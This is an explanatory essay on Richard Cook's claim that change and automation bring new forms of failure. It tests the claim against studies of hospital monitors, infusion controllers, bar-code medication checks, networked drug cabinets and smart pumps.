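# Richard I. Cook on how automation and change create new forms of failure

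## What did Cook claim about change and failure?

Richard I. Cook, who died in 2022, was an anesthesiologist and safety researcher. He studied how accidents happen in hospitals, aviation and large computer systems, and how the people who work there usually prevent them. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) summarizes what he learned in eighteen short numbered points. The fourteenth is headed "Change introduces new forms of failure." Cook was thinking mostly of new machines and programs that are brought in to make work safer or more precise, but later fail in ways the old equipment could not.

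Cook worked in software, as an engineer at Control Data Corporation, before taking his medical degree in 1986. In 1988 he began a long collaboration with David Woods, whose group at Ohio State University studied how people and machines share difficult work. He later founded the Cognitive Technologies Laboratory at the University of Chicago, held a professorship in Stockholm, and ended his career at a company that helps software firms learn from their failures, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook* (2022), an obituary by Woods and two other colleagues. The treatise is a laboratory note from the Chicago years. It is about four pages long, and no journal published it, according to Psych Safety's *How Complex Systems Fail*, an online entry on the text. It contains no data, and the evidence comes from field studies that Cook and Woods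 did in the same decade, including one, published in 1996, of a new computerised monitor in heart surgery.

### Point 14, step by step

Point 14 is only six sentences long, but the argument in it has five steps.

1. Overt accidents are rare in a well-defended system. People therefore turn to the minor failures that still happen often, and bring in new technology to get rid of them.
2. The technology removes many of those failures, which people already understood well.
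3. The same technology opens a path to a kind of failure that the old system did not have, and this one is rare and large.
4. Hardly anyone sees the path in advance. It is hard to see, and the people making the change look mostly at the benefits they expect from it.
5. Because the large accident is rare, further changes arrive before it happens. When it does happen, investigators face a system that has changed several times since, and they have trouble making out what the technology contributed.

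Cook hedges most of these claims. He writes that a low accident rate "may" encourage changes, that new technologies "often" introduce paths to catastrophe, and that the new catastrophes are "not uncommonly" worse than what the technology removed. He doesn't hedge the heading or his statement that the new failures are hard to see in advance.

In point 14, Cook states flatly that change creates ways of failing that the old system did not have. He also says, with hedges, that the new failures are often rarer than the ones removed and that some do more damage each time. He does not claim that change makes the whole system less safe on balance, since he never multiplies how often the new accidents happen by how bad they are. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence. For example, a device that makes a terrible accident possible can still prevent more harm each year than it causes.

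The wording of the severity claim leaves the comparison vague. If the technology removes only minor failures, then any catastrophe is worse than what it removed, and "not uncommonly" is an odd understatement. Cook probably also had in mind technologies that eliminate larger failures, but he gives no example.

Cook's colleagues at Adaptive Capacity Labs went further than he did in point 14. They credit him with revealing, in his later research on hospital computing, that poor designs would add workload and risks that outweighed the promised benefits. This is a claim of net harm, but it covers only badly designed systems in one industry.

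### Why a change brings new failures

Cook says almost nothing in the treatise about how change creates new forms of failure. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a long report that Cook co-wrote for the US military's human-factors information centre, gives a fuller account. Its starting point is that a new device changes the job, rather than simply doing the old job in a new medium.

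Part of the change is new tasks. Someone has to set up and configure the device, take it through its operating sequence, remember which screen holds which reading, and keep track of what the automation is doing. Each task allows mistakes that were impossible before the device arrived. The tasks may also cluster at the busiest moments, which the researcher Earl Wiener called clumsy automation.

Computers also increase coupling, the degree to which a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to others. Woods and colleagues argue that more coupling makes one failure more likely to set off a cascade, and makes diagnosis harder because symptoms may surface in parts of the system that seem unrelated to the failure. Cook (2012) raised the same worry in *Dissenting Statement*, a minority opinion on the safety of hospital information technology, where he wrote that adopting such systems amounts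 to placing "all the clinical eggs in a single basket."

The simplest illustration in *Behind Human Error* is an alarm clock. A person who sets an analog clock may be a few minutes off. A digital clock allows an exact setting, but its owner can confuse a.m. with p.m., and the alarm then goes off twelve hours from the intended time. This fits the existence claim, because the analog clock has no a.m./p.m. setting to get wrong, and the severity claim, because twelve hours is a much larger error than a few minutes. It doesn't settle the question of net harm, which depends on how often people confuse a.m. with p.m. and how much being slightly late every morning harms them.

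Most new flaws cause no harm for a long time, because an accident in a system with many layers of defence usually requires several faults to coincide. The psychologist James Reason used the term "latent failure" for an existing flaw that does harm only in combination with other events. Woods and colleagues give the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a maintenance error had disabled the emergency feedwater system. The consequences appeared only in the 1979 accident, when the plant needed that water.

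Point 4 of the treatise is that every complex system contains latent failures, and that the mixture keeps changing because technology changes, the organisation of work changes, and people keep trying to remove the flaws they know about. Point 14 is close to a special case of point 4, since a new device removes some latent failures and introduces others. Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, a primer for health care, likewise write that some vulnerabilities decay as tools and organisations change, while new ones appear. People who quote only the heading of point 14 leave out the failures that change removes.

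Cook argues that safety measures, like other changes, can create new forms of failure. In point 15 he says that organisations that blame an accident on human error usually try to block the particular act that came last in the chain. Cook thinks this achieves little, because the mixture of latent failures has already shifted and an identical accident was very unlikely anyway. The remedy also usually adds coupling and complexity, which creates more places for latent failures and makes a developing accident harder to catch. *A brief look at the New Look in complex system failure* (Cook, 1999), a one-page summary, draws this as a cycle in which an accident is blamed on human error, new rules, sanctions and technology make the system more complex, and new forms of failure lead to another accident. The reasoning is plausible for remedies that add something, such as another alarm or form, but weaker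 for those that remove a part. Cook offers no count of remedies to support the claim that they usually add complexity.

### An invented example

An invented example shows how the severity claim differs from the net-harm claim. A hospital has 100 minor failures of some kind every year, and each does 1 unit of harm. A new device prevents all of them but makes possible one kind of accident that does 3,000 units of harm each time. If the accident happens once in 30 years, it does an average of 100 units of harm a year, which equals the harm the device prevents. If it happens once in 20 years, the average rises to 150 units a year, and the device does net harm.

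The hospital would probably not find out for some time. If the accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−t/20), which is 78% for five years and 61% for ten. The benefit is visible within weeks, because the staff used to deal with about two of the minor failures every week and now have none. After five years the managers can point to about 500 avoided failures and, more likely than not, no accidents, so they would misjudge the device even though they had read their records correctly.

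It would take about 90 accident-free years to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below the break-even rate of one in 30 years, because at exactly that rate the chance of 90 years without an accident is e^(−3), or about 5%. Ninety hospitals could supply that record in one year, provided that they are similar and nothing links their accidents. A flaw in software that all ninety share could cause no accidents for a year and then cause one at every hospital at the same time. A good device would also often fail the test. If the true rate were one accident in 60 years, the device would save a net 50 units a year but have only a 22% chance of going 90 years without an accident.

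Cook's fifth step makes this worse, since no hospital keeps its equipment, staffing and procedures fixed for five years, let alone ninety. Woods and Cook add that an organisation under pressure may use an improvement to increase output instead of safety. If the invented hospital used its device to fit in more operations, and this took up half of the 100 units, the device would break even only at one accident in 60 years.

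None of this justifies a presumption against new devices. A different choice of accident rate could as easily have made the purchase an obviously good one. But a few years without an accident are roughly what one would expect whether the purchase was good or bad.

### Can anyone test it?

A theory that allows for long quiet periods before trouble arrives may seem impossible to disprove. Critics have made this complaint about a view related to Cook's, the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that Perrow's idea does not appear to be falsifiable. However long a system has run without such an accident, one may still happen tomorrow, and an analyst can draw the system's boundary so that a given accident counts or does not. They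 still want engineers to learn the idea because society behaves as though it were false. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, criticise their own discipline more broadly. They call its theories "untestable edifices" and list resilience engineering, the field Cook helped to start, among the research programmes that have stagnated.

The complaint has some force against Cook, but how much depends on which claim is at issue.

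The claim that every change creates new forms of failure cannot be refuted as it stands, because no search for new failures is ever complete, and anyone who sorts failures finely enough will find a new one after any change, such as a flat battery in a new device. The claim becomes testable only if somebody lists the known types of failure before the change. If close observers then followed a series of changes and saw only failures already on the list, that would count against it. The claim would probably survive such a test, so it is not very informative by itself. It is more useful to predict which new failures a particular change will bring.

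Cook's severity claim is empirical, but to test it he would first have to say how often "not uncommonly" is, since one change in ten and one change in two are very different findings. One would then take a set of changes and compare the failures each removed with the failures each added, in both frequency and harm per event. If the new failures were about as common and as mild as the old ones, Cook would be wrong. The sample would have to start from changes rather than accidents. Investigators write reports about disasters, so a collection of reports will make new failures look severe whether or not they usually are.

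Evidence against the net-harm claim would be a fall in total harm after a change, compared with similar places that did not make it, over a period long enough to include rare accidents. As the invented hospital shows, this comparison can be very hard to make. Neither a drop in everyday errors nor one spectacular accident is enough to settle whether a change did net harm.

Rae and colleagues ask safety researchers to watch people at work before they theorise, as Cook did in his operating-room studies. Such studies best support the claim that new kinds of failure exist, because an observer in the room can see a new kind of mistake but can't measure the rate of one that happens once in 30 years.

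### Using the claim without refusing change

Cook and his co-authors did not present these failures as a case against new technology. Woods and colleagues warn readers not to treat the potential for new breakdowns as part of a "go/no go decision", because the trouble comes from how people use a technology, not from the technology itself. In a 2012 dissent, written as a member of an Institute of Medicine committee, Cook said that health information technology had killed or maimed at least a few Americans, and that the full extent of the harm was unknown because nobody had looked for it systematically. He did not recommend a return to paper, but he wanted the Food and Drug Administration to regulate these systems as Class III medical devices, the class that includes external defibrillators, partly because makers of medical devices had to report patient harm and vendors of hospital software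 did not.

John Allspaw, a software engineer who worked on the infrastructure of large web sites and later founded a company with Cook, wrote about the treatise in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a November 2009 post on his blog, Kitchen Soap. He thought everyone in his industry should read it, and he agreed entirely with point 14. But he added that operations teams, the people who keep a site running, often used the point as grounds "to say 'No!' to change". He thought they should instead work with developers and product owners to reduce the risk of each change. He believed this took both technical and cultural work, and that releasing software early and often would not be enough by itself.

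Allspaw's agreement is one experienced engineer's testimony rather than a measurement, but his qualification follows from Cook's premises. Cook argues in point 4 that the mixture of latent failures changes with the organisation of work as well as with technology, so a team that blocked every release would still encounter failures it had not seen before.

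## What happened when computerised devices entered the heart surgery operating room?

Around 1990, Ohio State University's hospitals replaced the separate patient monitors in their heart surgery rooms with one computerised system. Cook worked there, and he and Woods studied how the staff learned to use it. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) describe 22 operations on the heart or chest. Most involved cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a heart-lung machine temporarily does the work of the patient's heart and lungs. They used process tracing, which means reconstructing, step by step, what people saw, thought and did during real work. The physicians had repeated problems with the new system, and the extra work tended to come when they were already busiest.

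Many of the concrete details come from a four-page paper that Cook, Woods and two colleagues had published five years earlier in NASA's *Fourth Annual Workshop on Space Operations Applications and Research (SOAR '90)* (1991). They thought the space station might get similar monitors. A physician watched at least two operations a week for several months, starting on the day the system came into use, and recorded who used it, how, and what else was going on. Woods and colleagues drew on the same research in their 1994 report, which also explains more generally why such devices cause trouble.

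### Many measurements behind one screen

During heart surgery the anesthesiologist monitors heart rhythm, several blood pressures, blood oxygen, and cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute. The old equipment had separate boxes for different measurements. The new system put them all on one colour screen, in windows that the user opened through menus. It also calculated further values from the raw measurements, recorded trends, and let users choose the order of the measurements on the screen.

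According to the NASA paper, setting up the new system took between twenty and sixty keypresses and at least seven branches of the menu. This had to happen as the patient came into the room, when the anesthesiologist was busy with other tasks, so technicians took it over. But the system sometimes crashed during an operation, and somebody then had to repeat the whole set-up at a critical moment. Separate monitors, by contrast, would seldom all fail together. Partly as a backup, the anesthesiologists kept an old heart-rhythm monitor running beside the new system for as long as the observers were there.

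Blood pressure and cardiac output caused more trouble, because physicians need to know both together at critical points in the operation. With the old equipment, they could look from one box to the other. In the new system, opening the cardiac output window automatically closed the large blood pressure graph and brought back small traces with no scale. The physicians had to switch back and forth, and each cardiac output measurement took considerably longer than before. The screen also showed blood pressure as a three-digit number, but this was an average that lagged 20 to 30 seconds behind the trace. Blood pressure often changes faster than that in heart surgery, so the physicians relied on the graph.

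In some lung operations, where the team monitored only one blood pressure, the same graph covered the traces for oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide, which anesthesiologists depend on to detect problems with a patient's breathing. Separate boxes could not fail this way unless one blocked the view of another, so this is a clear example of the new kind of failure in Cook's existence claim.

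Woods and colleagues compare such a screen to a keyhole. The system holds far more data than the screen can display at once, so the user sees related measurements one after another and has to remember the ones that are out of view. A user looking for the cause of a problem opens several windows and must then clear them, because an old window may cover the next important change. All this takes attention away from the patient, and it takes the most when the patient is in the most trouble, because the physician then needs to see more measurements and has to work the menus more often.

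This is what Wiener meant by clumsy automation, which helps when work is light and adds work when it is heaviest. A device can fit the definition and still save work overall. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a monitor saves 20 minutes of record-keeping in a four-hour operation but adds 3 minutes of handling on-screen windows. That is worthwhile if the 3 minutes are spread evenly, but it may not be if they all fall in the ten minutes when the patient comes off bypass and the heart has to take over again. The NASA paper also argues that total work is a poor measure of how well people can perform with a device.

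### How the physicians adapted

Cook and Woods sort the staff's adaptations into two kinds. In system tailoring, people change how a device is set up so they can keep working as before. In task tailoring, they change how they work to fit the device's limits.

The most inventive system tailoring kept a graph from hiding the oxygen and carbon dioxide traces. The staff first moved those traces up the screen, above the blood pressure. This kept them visible but separated the blood pressure from the heart-rhythm trace. The surgeons and anesthesiologists expected to find those two together, so the staff abandoned the arrangement. The technicians then plugged in extra blood pressure modules with nothing attached to them. The software reserved screen space for the missing pressures, and the graph covered that empty space instead of the oxygen trace.

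The staff generally turned a flexible display into a fixed one, with each measurement in its own place, much as with the old boxes. Woods and colleagues point out that this cancelled many of the advantages that were supposed to justify the new system.

Task tailoring included learning to manage the two competing windows. Early in the study, physicians left the cardiac output window open long after they had finished with it, but later they learned to put the blood pressure graph back. They also did as much work with the device as possible in quiet periods, and settled on a few fixed routes through the menus to avoid getting lost. Woods and colleagues print a chart of about half the menu structure, which shows that physicians left much of it unused during heart surgery in the first three months. Airline pilots similarly tended to abandon the flexible modes of their flight computers and fly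 the aircraft more directly when instructions from air traffic control began to change quickly near a busy airport.

System tailoring takes little effort once somebody has found a good arrangement, provided that the device can save its settings and someone on the staff remembers how to restore them. Task tailoring takes effort in every operation, because even a skilled physician, though faster than a novice, still has to switch windows. Cook and his co-authors also thought that the slower measurements gave physicians a reason to check cardiac output less often. That could matter more to patients than the extra keypresses, but the NASA paper has no figures on it.

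Some adaptations work in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, which makes them latent failures. Woods and colleagues call such adaptations brittle tailoring. Leaving the set-up to technicians is probably an example. It works well until the system crashes during an operation, when the anesthesiologist may have to rebuild a display that someone else has always prepared.

Successful adaptation also hides a device's flaws from its designers. A designer who visited after six months would probably have seen an experienced team using the monitor without apparent difficulty, and might not have asked about the modules with nothing attached. By then the staff may also have seen them as normal procedure.

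Woods and colleagues describe a case from aviation in which a workaround of this kind left a dangerous flaw in place. Before an airliner crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew had apparently entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in a different mode, so the plane descended at 3,300 feet per minute. A British Airways crew had earlier made the same mistake and recovered, and the airline's training captains had devised their own training to prevent it. Yet the airline's head of safety found its pilots reluctant to acknowledge that the design might be flawed. The training may well have protected British Airways passengers, but it didn't protect passengers on other airlines.

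The monitor study covered only 22 operations. The researchers did not make matching observations of the old monitors in use or measure how patients fared. With so few operations, they could not have detected a modest effect on patients anyway. Even if a device harmed nobody in 22 operations, its true rate of harm could be as high as one operation in eight, at the usual 95% confidence. The observers were also looking for burdens, and would have needed a different kind of study to find out what the physicians gained from trends and calculated values.

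### Drugs from a device that seemed to be off

The monitor caused extra work and awkward workarounds. Cook's group began another investigation after a more alarming series of incidents, in which heart surgery patients received drugs that nobody meant to give them. The group published this investigation in 1992, and Woods and colleagues summarise it.

The device was an infusion controller, which regulates how fast a drug drips into a vein. The physician enters a target in drops per minute, and the controller counts the drops and adjusts the flow. An anesthesiologist may have up to six of these ready in one heart operation, to deliver potent drugs that control blood pressure and heart rate. The NASA paper had cited drip controllers as an example of automation that reduces the operator's work, since otherwise somebody has to adjust a clamp on the tubing by hand.

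In each incident the drug flowed, sometimes very fast, while the controller was supposed to be off or halted. Either someone had assembled the equipment incorrectly or the device had malfunctioned. The controller had three buttons and a small display for the target rate and messages, and in some circumstances it gave little or no sign that the drug was flowing. This was a dangerous form of automation surprise, which is an automated action that the system's user did not expect or cannot explain.

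The alarms did not help much. They went off very often, and the same fault could produce several different messages, depending on modes that the display did not show. After a run of alarms, physicians found it very hard to tell whether the patient had received any drug in the meantime. The alarms were most frequent as patients came off bypass, when the physicians were busiest and most needed the controllers to work.

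The physicians noticed the changes in the patient's condition and treated them correctly by other means, without realising that the controller was the cause. No patient was harmed. In one incident with the same device, the patient's blood pressure fell, and the team identified the source only after its effects had ended. Woods and colleagues call the good outcomes lucky. They also cite a simulator study of anesthesiologists in which about a third undertreated a serious fall in blood pressure while concentrating too much on finding its cause.

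It is unclear how much of this was new. Before the controller, drug could run in by accident if someone left a clamp open. With the controller, it could also run in while the physician had good reason to think it had stopped, which made the mistake much harder to catch. These cases are therefore good evidence that automation can create new forms of failure, and they suggest how such a failure could be severe. Because the researchers started from incidents and worked backwards, the cases can't show how often this happened or how many dosing errors the controllers prevented.

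Hospitals' own inquiries may not supply such figures. Cook, Woods and another colleague examined every incident in one medical service over six months. Woods and colleagues report that when a clumsy computer system had played a part, the official review rarely considered its design. Reviewers focused on the people involved and how they should work around the device in future. Some anesthesiologists similarly spoke of "vigilance" as if noticing a problem depended mainly on effort.

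The 1994 report gives no count of these incidents, and the researchers judged for themselves which ones involved a clumsy system. They warn at length that people who know how an incident ended find its causes too obvious, and this applies to researchers who suspect the equipment as well as to managers who suspect the staff. But if the researchers are roughly right, hospitals recorded many failures as human error when their devices had helped to cause them, so nobody could use those records to work out how much harm the devices did.

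### Were these just learning problems or bad interfaces?

The physicians got better at managing the windows, and a few months of observation can't show what happens in the third year, so the trouble might have passed as they learned the new equipment. But Woods and colleagues argue that people who seem to be learning a device are often working around flaws that are still there. I think this is true of the monitor, since no amount of practice would put the blood pressure graph and the cardiac output window on the screen together, or make the averaged numbers arrive sooner.

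The learning explanation looks stronger for the infusion controllers, because better training might have prevented some of the faulty assembly. But the physicians already knew the device was easy to set up wrongly, and the precautions they took mostly failed.

Woods and colleagues half accept the objection that these were bad interfaces, which a competent designer would have avoided, but they say that all the devices more or less met the usual guidelines for making data available and legible. They don't report a formal check of the monitor or the infusion controller. *Evaluating the human engineering of microprocessor-controlled operating room devices* (Cook, Potter and colleagues, 1991) reports such a check on a simpler machine, a humidifier that warms and moistens the gas a patient breathes. The check used the guidelines of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation,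 which contain about 180 criteria. Sixty applied to the humidifier, and it met all but eight. The faults were mostly small, such as a light of the wrong colour or a warning in hard-to-read lettering, and the manufacturer could have corrected them without much effect on how the device worked in use.

The researchers then ran the humidifier in a laboratory, varying its settings and disconnecting its sensors. They found that it had two modes, one for warming up and one for normal running, and no indication of which was active. The low-temperature alarm meant that the gas was too cool in normal mode but that it was warming too slowly in warm-up mode, and the user had to clear the alarm differently in each. Any change to the temperature or humidity setting put the device back into warm-up mode. After some alarms the heater stayed off until the user reset it the right way, and nothing clearly showed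 that it was off.

A designer could therefore follow the checklist and still produce a device that misled its users. The critics are right, though, that most of the faults in these studies were design faults and that many could be fixed. A monitor can show blood pressure and cardiac output side by side, and an infusion controller can show plainly whether drug is flowing. Cook's group would not have disputed this, but they thought that designers would miss the important faults unless they studied a device where people use it, and that the pressures of a development project may keep designers from doing so.

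If the faults can be fixed, they are a poor reason to give up the technology, and Woods and colleagues repeat that they are not calling for that. Users may also have good reasons to tolerate the faults until then. Cook and colleagues report that staff in their hospitals clearly preferred the new humidifier to the old one, despite its hidden modes and ambiguous alarms. The old humidifier took longer to set up, was hard to maintain, and let water collect in the breathing tube.

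## Did automation elsewhere in hospitals cause more harm than it prevented?

Bar-code checks on medication, the automation with the best evidence here, probably did not cause more harm than they prevented. The checks created new ways for a dose to go wrong, but in one large American study they cut potentially harmful errors by about half. The evidence on infusion pumps is more mixed, and none of these studies was big enough to count the rare accidents that worried Cook.

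### Bar codes at the bedside

The US Department of Veterans Affairs required all 163 of its medical centres to adopt bar-code checks by 2000. A nurse scans the patient's wristband, and a laptop on the drug cart lists the drugs that are due. The nurse then scans each drug, and the software records it as given if it matches the list or shows a warning if the drug, dose, form or time is wrong. In an earlier analysis of 334 medication errors, 38% occurred at this last stage, when the nurse gives the drug.

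Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, looked for trouble that the new system might bring before it hurt anyone. Patterson watched 7 nurses for 21 hours at one hospital before the system arrived, and 26 nurses for 60 hours at three hospitals afterwards. The researchers picked 67 short cases out of the notes and identified five side effects:

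- The software removed drugs from the list by itself, which confused nurses.
- Nurses and physicians coordinated less well.
- Nurses skipped steps when they were busy.
- Nurses gave more priority to whatever the software monitored, especially giving drugs on time.
- Anything out of the ordinary became harder to do.

The skipped steps could defeat the check. Every nurse typed in at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband. Typing seven digits was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room, and it did not wake the patient. At one hospital, nurses scanned a spare wristband stapled to the paper record. Neither a typed number nor a stapled wristband shows who is in the bed. These workarounds are examples of task tailoring, like those of the physicians in heart surgery.

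Bar coding made unusual work harder, most clearly when a physician wanted to reduce a steroid dose gradually. Before bar coding, the physician could describe the whole schedule in one note, and a pharmacist estimated that checking it took less than a minute. After bar coding was introduced, Patterson watched a pharmacist spend 17 minutes splitting one such order into 14 separate orders that nurses could scan.

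Physicians no longer had the paper record they used to read at the bedside. In a focus group, all seven residents said they did not routinely look through a patient's drug orders in the new system because it took too long. They estimated that at another hospital, which used paper, they had checked each patient's orders about three times a week. Physicians who looked through the orders less often had fewer chances to catch a wrong one.

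### A dose that disappears from the list

The removed drugs are a textbook automation surprise. Research on aircraft cockpits had found that such surprises become more likely when automation can act without an instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them little sign of what it has done or will do next. Patterson and her colleagues recorded four cases in which the bar-code software surprised nurses. One involved a chemotherapy drug:

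1. The drug was on the nurse's list for its scheduled time.
2. The nurse could not give it yet, because the patient had no site for an intravenous line.
3. Some hours after the scheduled time, the software dropped the drug from the list without asking anyone.
4. The nurse expected to find the drug there and was surprised that it had gone.

The nurse realised that the patient still needed the drug and gave it. Nurses also caught the problem when the software dropped a sedative for a patient who had been off the ward for several hours. But a nurse who had just come on shift might not have known that anything was missing. On a paper record, a dose that nobody had given would normally stay on the page.

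This is good evidence that automation creates new forms of failure, but it doesn't support a more pessimistic claim. Patterson and colleagues say none of the five side effects is inherent in bar coding. For example, the software could show a removed drug in grey or prompt the nurse before removing it.

The study also has large gaps. One person made all the observations, guided by five theories about how people and machines get into difficulty, and the baseline was 21 hours of observation at one hospital. Some of the problems may have started before bar coding. For example, physicians used to mark urgent orders with a red code on the paper chart, but that signal largely disappeared when the hospitals moved to computerised ordering, at least a year before bar coding.

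The researchers did not set out to measure benefits, and they collected no data on medication errors because they wanted to avoid making the nurses nervous. Their 67 cases include nine in which the software caught a mismatch between the drug a nurse scanned and the one intended, and one in which it failed to catch a wrong patient. The nine cases show that the software also worked as intended, but nine to one is not a success rate because the researchers chose cases that interested them.

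### Forty drug cabinets and one safety check

The bar-code problems involved one system and its users. A more alarming kind of failure comes from two systems designed by separate teams. *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure*, by Wears and Cook, describes such a case. They published a journal version with Perry in 2005.

In 1994 a hospital installed computer-controlled drug cabinets to track stock and reduce errors and theft. By the time of the incident it had 40 of them, linked by a general-purpose network to the pharmacy's computers and the hospital's main records system. As a safety check, a cabinet released a drug only if the records system held an order that a pharmacist had approved. The emergency department did not use the check, because its patients often could not wait.

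The times below are approximate and run from when staff recognised that a patient in the emergency department was in severe respiratory distress.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks before | The hospital begins a major upgrade of the records system. A hardware failure then shuts the system down. |
| 11 days before | Pharmacy staff switch off the safety check so that the wards can get drugs. |
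| 1 day before | With the records system running again, they switch the check back on. |
| 1 hour before | The records system crashes. The patient arrives in the emergency department. |
| 30 minutes before | Pharmacy staff start to switch the check off again. |
| 20 minutes before | Cabinets begin to stop responding, including the one in the resuscitation area. The patient's breathing gets worse. |
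| 3 minutes after | Physicians order emergency drugs. |
| 6 minutes after | A nurse finds the cabinet frozen, with the message "Printer not available". |
| 12 minutes after | Physicians open the crash cart, which holds drugs for cardiac arrest, and prepare to put in a breathing tube if necessary. |
| 15 minutes after | Staff find one of the drugs in another treatment area and give it to the patient. |
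| 17 minutes after | Runners are carrying drugs up from the main pharmacy, one floor below. |
| 30 minutes after | The patient has received all the drugs, and her breathing begins to improve. |
| 45 minutes after | Staff restart the cabinet, and it works. |

The patient needed a breathing tube a few hours later, but went home after eight days with no lasting harm.

Switching the check on or off required the pharmacy's computer to exchange messages with every cabinet about every item it stocked. This time the messages multiplied until the cabinets were too busy handling them to respond to anyone at the keyboard. The emergency department's cabinets didn't use the check, so the operators had assumed they were safe, but they were on the same network as the rest. Most of the 40 cabinets seemed to recover by themselves, but the one in the resuscitation area stayed frozen. Interviews with hospital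 staff, computer specialists and the manufacturer's representative never established why the messages multiplied or why that cabinet did not recover.

Testing the cabinets and the records system separately would probably not have revealed the problem. This is what Cook meant by coupling, and it is strong evidence that automation can create new forms of failure. An ordinary drug cupboard can be empty, or someone can lose the key, but a crash in the records system can't make cupboards all over the hospital stop opening. The case also suggests that a new form of failure can be severe, since this one affected many cabinets at once and could have killed someone. But it is a single case in which nobody was injured, and it doesn't show how many errors the cabinets had prevented since 1994.

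The hospital's planners had considered that a cabinet might break down and thought the crash cart would be an adequate backup. They had not imagined a patient who urgently needed drugs to avoid a cardiac arrest. According to Wears and Cook, nurses and emergency physicians had raised safety objections, and the organisation treated them as obstructive. After the incident, some people at the hospital took the patient's recovery as evidence that the system was safe, while nurses stopped trusting it and began to hoard drugs.

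Both reactions are understandable. The staff coped, but partly by luck, since some of the drugs they needed were lying on top of another cabinet, waiting to go back into stock. A hospital with tighter stock control might not have had them there.

### Error rates before and after

To judge net harm, researchers have to count the errors that automation prevents as well as the ones it adds. Poon and colleagues did this in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), which studied an academic medical centre that was introducing bar coding together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the new system. Two clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed the patient.

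| | Without bar coding | With bar coding |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying out orders | 6.1% | 0% |

The observers counted errors whatever their cause, so the 6.8% should include ordinary mistakes that the new system caused. This makes the result much better evidence on net harm than a list of side effects. It is also weak evidence on the severity claim, because about 27% of the errors without bar coding were potentially harmful, compared with about 24% with it. The ordinary errors that remained were therefore not a more dangerous mix.

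Late and early doses also became 27% less common, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. Perhaps nurses were working harder to be punctual because the software recorded their timing, as nurses had told Patterson, and patients benefited little.

The study compared units before and after a change at one hospital, so other improvements may have contributed. Reviews of the research disagree about how typical the result is. Hutton, Ding and Wellman (2021), in *The effects of bar-coding technology on medication errors*, found that errors fell in every study they included. Young and colleagues (2010), in *Bar code technology and medication administration error*, found no consistent fall in the overall rate. They also noted that bar coding revealed types of error that hospitals had not detected before, which could raise a hospital's recorded error rate even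 if its care improved.

Some of the favourable evidence is weak. *Bar code medication administration systems* (2013), a policy briefing, traced the evidence for lower error rates to voluntary incident reports and found that controlled observational studies had inconsistent results. Voluntary reporting can miss nearly all adverse events. In a study cited by the Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), 33% of hospital admissions involved adverse events, but the hospitals' own reporting systems picked up only 1% of those events. Poon's observers did not depend on such reports, so their result deserves more weight.

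More recently, Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) concluded from four systematic reviews that bar coding may reduce errors of dose, drug, patient and route (such as giving an injection in place of a tablet), but has little effect on timing errors. Their paper, *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, is the plan for a new British study. Results vary considerably between hospitals, and workarounds can add new risks. Most of the research is American, and American hospitals usually supply drugs in single-dose packs, whereas British wards mostly keep them in the manufacturers' original packs. Bar coding may therefore work less well, or at least differently, in Britain.

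None of this rules out a rare disaster. Poon's observers watched about 7,300 doses on units with bar coding. If the system caused a catastrophe once in every 2,400 doses, they would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing none, yet a hospital that gave a million doses a year would have more than 400. The hospital would notice that many, but it could easily have one every few years without any study of this kind detecting it. The British researchers plan to watch 1,200 doses in each of three hospital trusts, which is enough to estimate an error rate of 5.6% to within 1.3 percentage points, but far too few to study rare accidents.

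A rare accident would still have to be very bad to cancel the benefit. If the fall from 3.1% to 1.6% held for all million doses, bar coding would prevent 15,000 potentially harmful errors a year. Most such errors injure nobody. If one in a hundred did, to invent a figure, the system would prevent 150 injuries a year, and its rare accidents would have to injure an average of 150 patients a year to do as much harm as it prevents. This is the same comparison as in the invented hospital earlier, except that here the reduction in errors was measured.

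### Smart pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump also stores dose limits for a library of drugs, and it warns the nurse or blocks the setting when a dose is outside them. Unlike the bar-code results, the evidence on smart pumps does not make clear whether they prevent more harm than they cause.

Rothschild and colleagues (2005), in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety*, found that the pumps had no measurable effect on serious medication errors among critically ill patients. This is probably partly because nurses often bypassed the drug library, and doing so prevented the pumps from warning them.

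Other studies were more favourable. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (2023), a review, cites one that reported an 80% fall in infusion-related drug errors. It also cites a two-year study in an adult intensive care unit that credited the pumps with preventing 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most severe. But a count of prevented errors leaves out any that the pumps caused, so it can't establish the net effect.

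Better use of the pumps may help. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control of IV medications* (2023), another review, describes a 2018 study by Schnock and colleagues, apparently in hospitals that already had smart pumps. After an effort to reduce errors, infusions at the wrong rate fell from 5.1% to 2.2%, though the change was not statistically significant. Failure to use the pump or its drug library properly hardly changed, going from 11.7% to 11.4%. The study is of limited use for answering Cook's question about net harm because it did not compare smart pumps with ordinary ones.

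### Cook's dissent

By 2011 the US government had committed about $32 billion to health information technology, largely on the argument that it would prevent human error. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, asked a committee to review the technology's safety. Cook was the only member to dissent from the committee's recommendations. He wanted the Food and Drug Administration to regulate health software as a Class III medical device, the strictest class.

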